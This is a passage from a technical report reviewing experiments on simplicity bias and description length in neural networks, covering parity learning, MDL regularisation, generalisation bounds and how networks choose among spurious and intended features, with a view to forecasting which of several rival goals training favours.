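Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The counts fitted a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), which implies that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. They wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and scored its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings made of repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity.

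Earlier researchers studied only random weights, and connected their results to training by assuming that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, samples almost evenly from the weights that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For each combination of data set and architecture, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts until each made no errors on the training set. They then recorded how often the trained networks produced each labelling of a test set. For comparison, they estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labelling. The estimate used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

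The two probabilities correlated closely for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of gradient descent. Labellings that fitted the same training set had estimated probabilities that differed by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found one of the few with high probability. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the map, not the training algorithm. They also found smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size.

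The design resembles the problem of rival goals because it measures which functions training favours among those that fit the training data equally well. However, the test items came from the same source as the training items. The networks were also wide enough to behave much like the infinite-width approximation, and researchers do not yet understand well how networks in that limit learn new features.

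### Weakening the bias on purpose

These results left open whether the simplicity bias caused the good performance or just accompanied it. In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues addressed this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. They returned to seven yes-or-no inputs and used networks with ten layers of 40 units. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. With these units, increasing σ, the spread of the random starting weights, makes a network's output react chaotically to small changes in its input and weakens the bias towards simple functions.

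The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the 64 training labels, and a learner that chose evenly among them did no better than chance. On simple target functions, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8. The function that the σ = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically settled on functions more complex than the target. The advantage of the σ = 1 networks shrank as targets became more complex, and both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

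The σ = 8 networks still had a strong bias by most standards. Their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If each has probability proportional to 2^−αK, all the functions of complexity K together have a weight proportional to

2^K × 2^−αK = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1 the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 together have 1,024 times the weight of functions of complexity 20. In one comparison with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the σ = 1 network gave no solutions with a complexity much above 70, and the σ = 8 network gave none with a complexity much below 70.

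Mingard and colleagues then predicted the complexity of trained networks without simulating any training. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity K, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at that level, then multiplied the average by the proportion of random networks at that level. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent, for both values of σ and for several targets and sizes of training set. Changing σ also affects how gradients pass through a network, so comparing the two values does not fully isolate the effect of the distribution over random networks. However, the calculation matched the trends for both values without using gradients.

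This is the best evidence that training can behave like an Occam prior. Similar networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also did worse as σ increased, although Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the full prediction for these. The exact results concern functions with 128 possible inputs, described in a code that depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. Mingard and colleagues also suggest that much recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

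### Parity

Suppose a task has 20 yes-or-no inputs and the label is the parity of ten of them, meaning whether an odd number of those ten are "yes". There are 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs from 20, so specifying the right ten takes about 17.5 bits, plus a short program that computes parity. An arbitrary function of 20 such inputs needs a table of 2^20 bits, or about a million.

Parity also takes little data to identify. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong parities. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong parity remains is below 1%. A computer can then quickly find which bits the parity depends on by solving a set of equations.

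The same task is hard for gradient training because a nearly correct answer is no better than a random one. The parity of nine of the right ten inputs matches the label half the time. Training adjusts each weight according to how some quantity inside the network correlates with the labels. For any fixed quantity, the squared correlations with all 184,756 candidate parities add up to at most one, because the parities are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlation with the correct parity is therefore at most 1/184,756 on average, so a typical correlation is about 1/430. Estimating a correlation from a batch of 256 examples gives a random error of about 1/16, which is about 27 times larger than the correlation itself. Going from ten relevant inputs out of 20 to 11 out of 22 multiplies the number of candidates by nearly four.

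Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, traces the theory to a 1998 result by Kearns, who showed that learners that receive only averages over examples need exponentially many averages to learn the hardest parities. However, in experiments that Paren summarises, standard networks did learn parities of a few inputs, often improving suddenly after a long period in which the loss showed no sign of progress.

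Parity may also be one of the simple functions that random weights rarely produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that functions tend to be more probable when their output is less sensitive to changes in the input. Parity is extremely sensitive, since changing any relevant input always changes the label.

Paren's experiments, published in October 2026, compared a small transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In each task, half of the d input bits determined the label. With d = 16 and 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned the rule and labelled new inputs correctly. The training examples covered about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. A network that memorised them would have fitted the training data equally well, so this result is evidence for a bias towards the short rule.

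Results with more data are harder to reconcile with a two-part code. The table gives the transformer's accuracy for d = 18, where naming the nine relevant inputs takes 15.6 bits. One set of runs had a limit of 10,000 training steps, and the other had a limit proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training accuracy, fixed limit | Test accuracy, fixed limit | Training accuracy, growing limit | Test accuracy, growing limit |
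|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

In a two-part code, each extra example increases the parity rule's advantage over a list of labels. But under the fixed limit, the transformer did no better than guessing, even on its training data, when the number of examples rose from 8,000 to 80,000. Paren attributes this to slower optimisation, because the network needed more steps when the data were more varied. With newly generated examples in every batch, the transformer failed at d = 12 after about 2.6 million examples, although there are only 4,096 different inputs and specifying the six relevant input positions takes less than 10 bits.

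The order of training also mattered. In a test with 80,000 examples, Paren got the best results by training the transformer on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps and on all of it for the rest. A formula that contains only the lengths of the hypotheses and the data cannot represent this path dependence.

The multilayer perceptron improved steadily with more data and reached d = 22 with 80,000 examples. When some of the labels were wrong, the transformer did better, while the perceptron often memorised the errors. These differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate, and weight decay and other regularisation that the perceptron lacked.

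### Activation functions

How simple parity is for a network depends partly on the network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Most networks in the early experiments used ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself for a positive one. Each ReLU unit can add only one bend to a graph of the output. The parity of ten inputs flips ten times as the number of active inputs goes from zero to ten, so its graph needs many bends.

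A single cosine unit could compute the same function, the parity of the ten relevant inputs. If those inputs have weight π and the others have weight zero, the unit's output is cos(πn), where n is the number of relevant inputs that are on. This equals 1 when n is even and −1 when n is odd.

According to Paren, Teney and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the simplicity bias comes from particular components, including activation functions, and in 2025 they designed activation functions that produce a bias towards complex functions instead. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reports that Teney and colleagues also found ReLU networks nearly optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Mingard and colleagues' results with tanh show that the starting weights matter too, although σ made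 little difference with ReLU units. A forecaster therefore can't assume a simplicity bias of standard strength and has to check the network's architecture and starting weights.

Even a cosine unit wouldn't make parity easy to train, because the limit on correlations holds for any activation function, as long as nobody chose the starting weights with the answer in mind. So changing the activation function could reduce a rule's description length to almost nothing while leaving gradient descent with the same tiny signal.

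### Starting from a perfect solution

With parity, training may fail because it can't reach the short solution. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, removed this obstacle by supplying the solution at the start. They used six formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the simplest, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For each language, they had a network that gave every possible next symbol exactly the right probability. These networks were small and recurrent, meaning that they read one symbol at a time and kept a memory.

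They then continued the optimisation under four objectives. The first was the number of bits needed to encode the data using the network. The second and third added a standard penalty on the weights, either L1 (the sum of their absolute values) or L2 (the sum of their squares). The fourth instead added the number of bits needed to describe the network, which makes it a two-part code. This code writes weights as fractions, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller number 1,117/50,000.

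Gradient descent can't minimise a number of bits directly, because the number changes in jumps. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. The table shows how far the encoded length of new strings was above the best possible value.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
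| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The negative value is possible because the test strings are only a finite sample of the language. Networks in the last column could grow to at most three times the description length of the perfect network.

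The standard penalties fail here because they measure the size of the weights, and a small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits. In principle, one weight could store the whole training set. L2 is closely related to weight decay, so these results also fit the earlier caution that small weights do not guarantee short programs.

The description-length objective missed by 2% in two cases. For two kinds of bracket, the search replaced the perfect network, which took 579 bits, with a flawed one of 327 bits. The flawed network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total was about 243 bits shorter, and the objective selected the wrong rule while working as intended. In a second experiment, where only weights could change, the search found a 490-bit network that encoded the training data exactly as well as the perfect one. The crossover formula gives (490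 − 327)/8.75, which means that about 19 times as much training data of the same kind would have favoured this network over the flawed one.

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from perfect weights on three of the languages, without the description-length penalty. The number of bits needed to encode new strings rose every time, ending between 0.1% and 1.0% above the optimum with no penalty and between 0.3% and 5.0% above with L1 or L2. The number of bits needed to write down the weights grew much more, in one case from 148 to about 4,900. That increase exaggerates the change in the network. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.50013 adds many digits but hardly affects what the network does, so a measure based on volume would barely change.

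The evidence against L1 and L2 is therefore stronger than the evidence against gradient descent itself, though it comes from one penalty strength in the gradient experiments and one random seed. According to the paper's abstract, the description-length objective selects perfect solutions whatever the optimisation algorithm, but the experiments tested it only with genetic search.

### The shortest network and the trained network

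Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove what would happen if training found the network with the shortest description. They define a small programming language with loops, additions and comparisons, and show how to turn any program in it into a ReLU network. For a program with L statements, V variables and no value above B, the network's description length is at most a constant times L³V² log₂ B. The description is this short because it includes each repeated block of layers only once, along with the number of repetitions.

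Suppose that such a program labels n random examples. The theorem concerns the shortest network that fits all of them, and gives an average error rate on new examples from the same source of at most

C × L³V² ln B / n

where C is an unspecified constant. The proof uses the counting argument behind the error bound at the start of this report. There are at most e^(cs) networks with descriptions of up to s symbols, for some constant c, so if n is large enough, it is unlikely that two of them agree on every training example and still differ often elsewhere. The network built from the program is in this set and fits the data. The shortest network that fits the data cannot be longer, so it is in the set too, and the two must nearly agree.

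Their main example is a program that tests whether a number up to N is prime, with L = 11, V = 9 and B = N². For N equal to one million, L³V² ln B is about 3 million. Even if C were 1, the guarantee would be vacuous until the training set had more than about 3 million examples, three times as many as there are numbers to test. But the logarithm grows slowly, so for N equal to a trillion the figure is only about 6 million. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful analysis could reduce the powers of L and V.

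The theorem assumes that someone has found the network with the shortest description, and it doesn't analyse any training method. The proof constructs a network by turning each loop in a program into B + 1 copies of the same layers, and the prime program has three nested loops. For numbers up to 1,000, B is a million, so the network has more than 10^18 layers. Its description is short only because a few symbols can specify how often to repeat a block. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of an existing network, and nobody could build this one. A network with an even shorter description may also test for primes, but the proof gives no way to find it.

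In an earlier test with parity, Shaw and colleagues found a similar gap between hand-set and trained weights in a network of practical size.

Finding the shortest network would not solve the problem of rival goals either. Chatterjee and Sudijono consider what happens if all the training numbers are non-prime. The program that always outputs zero then fits the data and is shorter than the prime test, but it would be wrong on any prime. Their guarantee still becomes stronger, because it covers only new numbers from the same source.

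### Simple models and simple classes

Researchers often explain the success of neural networks by saying that training favours simple functions and that simple functions generalise. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that the second claim lacks a proof. Classical learning theory has a proof about simplicity, but it applies to a class of models, meaning all the functions a learner might choose. A class is simple in this sense if it can't fit arbitrary labels. If it is simple enough for the amount of data, then with high probability every function in it performs about as well on new data as on the training data.

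That proof doesn't depend on how complex the individual functions are. The same guarantee holds for a thousand very complicated functions, fixed in advance, as for a thousand simple ones. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but for suitably chosen sets of points of any size, adjusting α can fit any yes-or-no labels.

Modern networks don't form a simple class of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which standard networks fitted randomly labelled images almost perfectly. Newer explanations of generalisation therefore appeal to properties of the single function that training selects, such as small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who give Mingard and colleagues' 2025 paper as an example, say they know of no theorem that links such properties to good generalisation as the classical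 theorems do for classes. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method. The measures of simplicity also depend on the choice of description language.

The best reply is that the error bound at the start of this report is a relevant theorem. It depends on the length of the particular rule that fits the data, and it holds however complex the world is. Other researchers have used bounds of this kind to get meaningful guarantees for large networks by compressing them after training. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer in a footnote that these bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. But once a network exists, anyone can check whether it is compressible by compressing it, so no assumption is needed for that network.

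The reply works for a given network if the code was fixed in advance, but it doesn't explain why training produced a compressible network. The guarantee still comes from the scarcity of short codewords, so any other code fixed in advance would work equally well, including one that gave short codewords to functions that people find complicated.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related theorem in which simplicity doesn't appear at all. Let U be the set of functions that fit m training examples, and let P(U) be the probability that random weights compute one of them. If a learner picks functions from U in proportion to P, its average error rate ε on new data from the same source satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

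−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If P(U) is 2^−50, m is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, the error rate is at most 4.6%. This bound depends on how much weight the network's prior gives to functions that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggest that for ordinary data the well-fitting functions with the most weight are also simple, but the theorem would hold even if they were not.

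Two goals that score equally well throughout training both belong to U, so a low error rate gives no reason to expect one over the other. For a learner that samples in proportion to P, the odds between them are P(f₁)/P(f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the behaviours that the goals produce. The upper bound on P doesn't determine this ratio, because the probability of either behaviour may be far below its bound. A forecaster has to estimate the ratio with the actual network, on inputs where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

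## Predicting which of several features a network will use

The most direct tests of description length as a predictor concern features rather than goals. A feature is any property of an input, such as the colour of an image, that a network can use to choose its output. Researchers construct training data in which several features predict the label, then test the network on data in which those features predict different labels to find out which one it uses. If they measure the description length of the rule for each feature beforehand, they can predict which feature the network will use and check the prediction.

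### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures of handwritten digits into those below 5 and those from 5 upwards. Each picture belonged to one of two groups and had up to three useful features:

- The digit's shape determined the label, although the researchers could flip a chosen share of the labels at random.
- The digit was red or green. In one group red went with the higher label, and in the other group green did. If one group was larger, colour alone predicted the label better than chance.
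- A watermark, made of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge, came from a bank of random patterns that only one group used.

A network that has memorised the watermarks can work out the group and then read the label from the colour. This rule predicts even the flipped labels exactly, because the researchers chose the colours after flipping. But it fails on pictures with new watermarks, and the colour rule fails when the relative sizes of the groups change. Only the shape rule still works after both changes.

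Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's hypothesis cost by shuffling every feature the rule did not use, training networks from scratch on larger and larger samples, and calculating the regret. The data cost was the loss on new pictures with the original mix of features. They also considered half-learned versions of each rule, such as one that picks up only crude geometry from the digits. Cutting a learning curve short gives such a version, which has a lower hypothesis cost and a higher data cost per picture. For each number of training pictures N, they predicted that networks would use the feature whose rule had the shortest total description length.

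They then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on N pictures with all the features in place. To see how much a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature across the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell.

In one scenario, colour agreed with the label 75% of the time, shape was always right and there were no watermarks. The calculation predicted that networks would use colour when they had little data and shape when they had more. In a second scenario, the groups were equal in size, which made colour useless by itself, 15% of labels were flipped, and each group had 50 watermarks. The calculation predicted that networks would switch from shape to watermarks as the data increased. In both scenarios the networks switched at about the predicted dataset sizes, but the switch was gradual, while the calculation predicted an abrupt one. Near the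 switching point, a network can combine part of the harder feature with what remains useful in the easier one.

Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise in the colours and labels and different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. A colour that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode, while one that is right 98% of the time leaves only 0.14. If the hypotheses have the same description lengths in both cases, the crossover formula implies that a network should need almost six times as much data before it gives up the more reliable colour.

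### Why more data can help and then harm

Suppose the colour rule takes 20 bits to describe, the shape rule 1,000 and the watermark rule 5,000 (these lengths are invented). The colour rule is right 75% of the time, and the watermark rule is always right. The table shows where the total description lengths cross for different shares of flipped labels.

| Flipped labels | Shape overtakes colour | Watermarks overtake shape |
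|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,870 pictures | 13,970 pictures |
| 15% | 4,860 | 6,560 |
| 20% | 10,970 | 5,540 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the robust shape rule has the shortest total description length between about 1,900 and 14,000 pictures. More data helps up to about 1,900 pictures, because the colour rule's errors come to take too many bits to encode. Beyond about 14,000, more data does harm, because the flipped labels come to take too many bits to encode and the watermarks predict them. With 20% flipped, the shape rule never has the shortest total.

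Marty and colleagues call the interval a robustness window and suggest that limiting training data can keep a network inside it. They tested the two ends on separate data sets, so no single experiment covered all three rules. The upper end exists only if the labels contain errors that some other feature predicts. The system that learns to label code from a fallible engineer's judgements meets this condition.

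A similar rise and fall occurs in transformers. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained them on sequences from a fixed number of tasks, such as linear regressions with different coefficients. A network could memorise the training tasks and work out which one a sequence came from, or it could learn a general method for estimating any coefficients from a sequence. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first came close to the general method and later switched to memorising, which predicts the training tasks better but fails on new ones. A formula that weighs each method's loss against its complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under conditions not used to fit it. However, the formula has three fitted parameters, so this is a weaker test than predicting a switch from measurements made in advance.

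*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Moya and colleagues that a model that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses can keep relying on a spurious feature even with unlimited data of the same kind. As a remedy, the paper studies adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a tie between a long answer and a short one counts against a rule that rewards length.

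### Learning speed or description length?

Marty and colleagues measure each hypothesis's description length from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose choices they predict. A critic could therefore object that their prediction is based on learning speed and that description length is only another name for it.

The objection is serious because a much cruder account predicts changes in the same directions as the two-part calculation. Suppose that training produces the most accurate rule that can be learned from N examples. The network would then switch from colour to shape once it had seen enough digits to classify more than 75% of them correctly by shape. Noisier colours would lower that threshold and make the switch earlier, and more watermarks would take more examples to memorise and delay it. The numerical accuracy of the two-part calculation is better evidence for it,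 but Marty and colleagues did not compare the calculation with the cruder account.

Their forecast could still have failed, because they measured each feature separately and features can interfere with each other when a network learns them together. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that learning speed and accuracy, measured on isolated features, predict which feature a network will use when several are available. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) assumes from the start that ease of learning predicts which feature a network uses. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with "Optimization Complexity", the smallest number of examples from which gradient training can learn a feature to a given accuracy. It then assumes that shortcuts have lower Optimization Complexity than multi-step reasoning, which is plausible but would need measuring in each case.

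Yang and colleagues' theorem does not answer the objection, because it relates regret to a code that the training algorithm defines. A measure of description length that uses no learning curve would answer it better, and one is easy to calculate for the watermarks. Listing one group's 50 patterns takes at most 50 × 32 = 1,600 bits, and any pattern not on the list belongs to the other group. The length of this list doubles when the number of patterns doubles. If the observed switching points tracked this length, they would support a claim about description length that goes beyond learning speed.

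Other measures start from a trained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) derives a description length from the volume of nearby weight settings that perform similarly, measured under the distribution of initial weights. Abudy and colleagues count the bits needed to write the network down. A forecaster could train a separate network on each feature alone and compare the networks' description lengths using either method.

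The clearest test would use a rule that is short but slow to learn, such as parity. If the group depended on the parity of ten watermark pixels, a measure based on program length would predict an early switch to the watermarks, while one based on regret would predict a late switch or none. Learning speed may be all that matters to someone who can run such experiments before training a system. A measure independent of learning speed would be most useful for goals that nobody can isolate in a data set.

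### Sequence models with ambiguous examples

If 3 maps to 6, then 4 could map to 6 (always answer 6), 7 (add 3) or 8 (double). In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) gave problems of this kind to networks that turn one sequence into another. In one task, the only training example mapped a string of a's to an equally long string of b's. A network could learn to count the a's or to produce the same output every time. The researchers trained each network from 100 random starts and tested it on strings up to ten symbols longer or shorter.

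The table gives the results for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) without the attention mechanism that transformers use. Description lengths are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Length of the training string | Runs that always counted | Runs that always repeated | Length under counting | Length under repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 88.27 | 48.67 |
| 20 | 7% | 0% | 2.49 | 55.67 |
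| 30 | 97% | 0% | 0.01 | 72.67 |
| 40 | 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 97.51 |

In the same task, transformers and convolutional networks repeated the memorised output in over 90% of runs, whatever the length of the string. The networks also differed on a task where they could output either the middle symbol of a nested string or the symbol at a fixed position. Every convolutional network used the fixed position, while 69% of transformers used the middle and none used the fixed position. So no single ranking of rules holds for all networks.

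The ranking can also change with details that seem unrelated to the rule. In a third task, the training example mapped a string to one twice as long. The LSTM without attention learned to add a fixed number of symbols in 95% of runs when the input had ten symbols, and to double the length in 94% when it had twenty. Network size and dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, mattered less. Varying them changed the preferred rule in only three of 136 cases.

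Description length agreed with behaviour in all these tasks, and it revealed preferences even when no run followed a rule perfectly, as in the first row of the table. But this agreement is weak evidence that description length can forecast behaviour. To measure a rule's length, Kharitonov and Chaabouni first trained the network on the ambiguous examples and then encoded the test answers that the rule would give. A network that already tends to count will give the counting answers high probability, so they will have a short code. As Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out, if all the test answers are encoded in one block, the description length is the trained network's loss on those answers. Their method is a sensitive measure of a preference that training has already produced. Marty and colleagues' design is a stronger test of prediction because it measures the features' description lengths before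 the features compete.

### Probing cost in language models

Language models often contain information they do not use. BERT, a language model from 2018, represents who did what to whom well enough for a probe to recover it with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on a standard test of inference, a BERT model concluded from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer, because the two sentences contain the same words. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two quantities explain which feature a model uses. One is how hard each feature is to extract before fine-tuning, measured by a prequential code. The other is how many training examples contain the spurious feature without the intended one, and so count against the spurious one.

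The first experiment used an LSTM trained on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features had similar measured description lengths, about 290 bits for the intended feature and 360 for the spurious one. The network learned the intended rule perfectly even when only one training example in a thousand separated the two. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its measured description length was about 398,000 bits, and the network kept making errors even with many separating examples. That length is nearly twice the 200,000 bits needed for a plain list of the labels, because the networks overfitted the early blocks. It reflects how badly this learner handles the rule and is far longer than the rule's shortest description.

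The main experiments used 20 pairs of features in artificially generated English sentences. In one pair, the intended feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb was singular. Lovering and colleagues trained each model on about 2,000 sentences and found the smallest share of separating examples that gave nearly perfect results. They compared this share with the ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the intended feature's. A higher ratio means the intended feature is relatively easy to extract, so the correlation should be negative. It was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, all pretrained language models, and −0.58 for an LSTM with pretrained word vectors.

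When the intended feature was the easier one to extract, models learned it even if the two features always occurred together in training. Only inductive bias could have determined which feature they learned in that case, so the result is most relevant to rival goals that fit the training data equally well.

The measure has the same weakness as regret. Lovering and colleagues call it probing, but they trained the whole network, not a small classifier on fixed activations. And because they could rarely write natural sentences with only the intended feature, they measured how easy that feature was to extract by how quickly the model learned to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. Those examples also distinguish the two rules in the main task, so some correlation is almost inevitable. They also say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model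 to use a feature.

#### Training by reward

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same pattern holds when a model learns from reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text if it did not. The table shows the features' description lengths in bits. It also shows what share of training prompts had to contain one feature without the other before the model earned high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

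| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Cost of intended | Cost of spurious | Ratio | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed second | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | None |
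| Dollar sign, placed first | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | None |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. In both cases, the model relied on the dash unless the training data gave strong evidence against it, regardless of which feature the designers intended it to use.

A two-part code accounts for the order of the last column but not the amounts. In the first three rows, the intended feature takes 736, 90 and 61 more bits to describe than the spurious one. If each separating prompt counted just one bit against the spurious rule, an ideal learner would need about that many prompts. The training set had 24,576 prompts, so the shares in the table correspond to about 12,300, 1,230 and 250 separating prompts. GPT-2 needed roughly 4 to 17 times as many as the ideal learner. The comparison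 is rough because the bit counts come from a labelling task, while GPT-2 learned from reward.

Examples that separated the two features also failed to teach some models the intended rule. These models stopped responding to the spurious feature alone but still did badly on prompts with only the intended feature, a type of prompt that had never appeared in training. When half the prompts were evidence against the dash, the model that should have learned to count spaces seems to have learned to write negative text almost regardless of the prompt. Cruz and colleagues suggest that models may have treated each familiar type of prompt as a separate case. Evidence against a proxy therefore doesn't always support the intended rule, since a third rule may fit the evidence as well.

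This set had only six tasks, and Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model earned little reward on prompts with neither feature. They found the same pattern in four tasks that used a toxicity score as the reward, and in a larger GPT-2, although they used the smaller model's costs to predict the larger model's behaviour.

### Predictivity and availability

A network may use a feature that is less reliable than another and no shorter to describe. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how often it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. They generated inputs of 100 numbers that contained two features, each a quantity whose sign predicted the label. They made one feature more available by multiplying it by a constant before adding the two together.

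When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one, and they could rely more on a large enough feature even if it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a clear bias toward the larger feature, the core feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut was right 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Networks without a nonlinear activation function had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce one.

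A forecast based on program length fits these results poorly. With a rule that uses one feature, encoding each label takes 0.61 bits if the feature is the shortcut and 0.47 if it is the core feature, so the core feature saves about 450 bits over the 3,200 training examples. Both rules check the sign of one weighted sum, so their programs are about equally long. Ignoring a shortcut that is 64 times as large requires aiming the weights about 64 times as precisely in one direction, which adds only log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An ideal two-part learner restricted to these two rules would therefore choose the core feature. Regret might still predict the networks' choice if they learn the smaller feature much more slowly, but Hermann and colleagues did not measure regret.

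They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's size and μ the average distance of its values from zero before scaling, in standard deviations. Size creates no bias in a linear network, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 60% of the time has a μ of 0.25, so the network is more sensitive to the less accurate feature if it is more than about five times as large as the other. The proof approximates the ReLU network and assumes little variation within each class. The bias appears only in a ninth-order term, so the analysis explains the direction of the effect better than its strength.

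Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in ResNet-18, a standard image network. It relied too heavily on the colour of a large circle compared with that of a small square, even when the square was more predictive. On photographs of birds, it relied on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network classify birds more accurately when the background was misleading. These changes hardly affect the length of the rule "go by the background", but they change what the network learns from the background.

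### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the probing-cost experiments on language models released in 2025 or 2026. The models in the original tests are several generations old. Marty and colleagues' paper is recent, but they used small networks because each point on a learning curve required training a new network to convergence. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly applied measures of simplicity bias to simple models and had not validated them on large ones. It studied CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions, and found that versions with a stronger simplicity bias did better out of distribution after further training.

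The language model Tülu 3 tends to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics questions, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced this habit to examples in the model's training data. Changing the number of examples with and without the phrase changed how often the model used it, and removing the phrase from the data eliminated the habit. This fits the claim that evidence in the training data affects which features a network uses, but the experiment did not measure how easy the feature was to extract.

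In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models could follow an abstract rule or learn which role each token usually played. When each token always had the same role in training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed tests that reversed the roles, while models with a larger vocabulary passed. Description length could naturally explain this difference, because a table assigning each token one of two roles takes about one bit per token and so grows with the vocabulary, while the abstract rule does not. The experiment did not measure the length of either.

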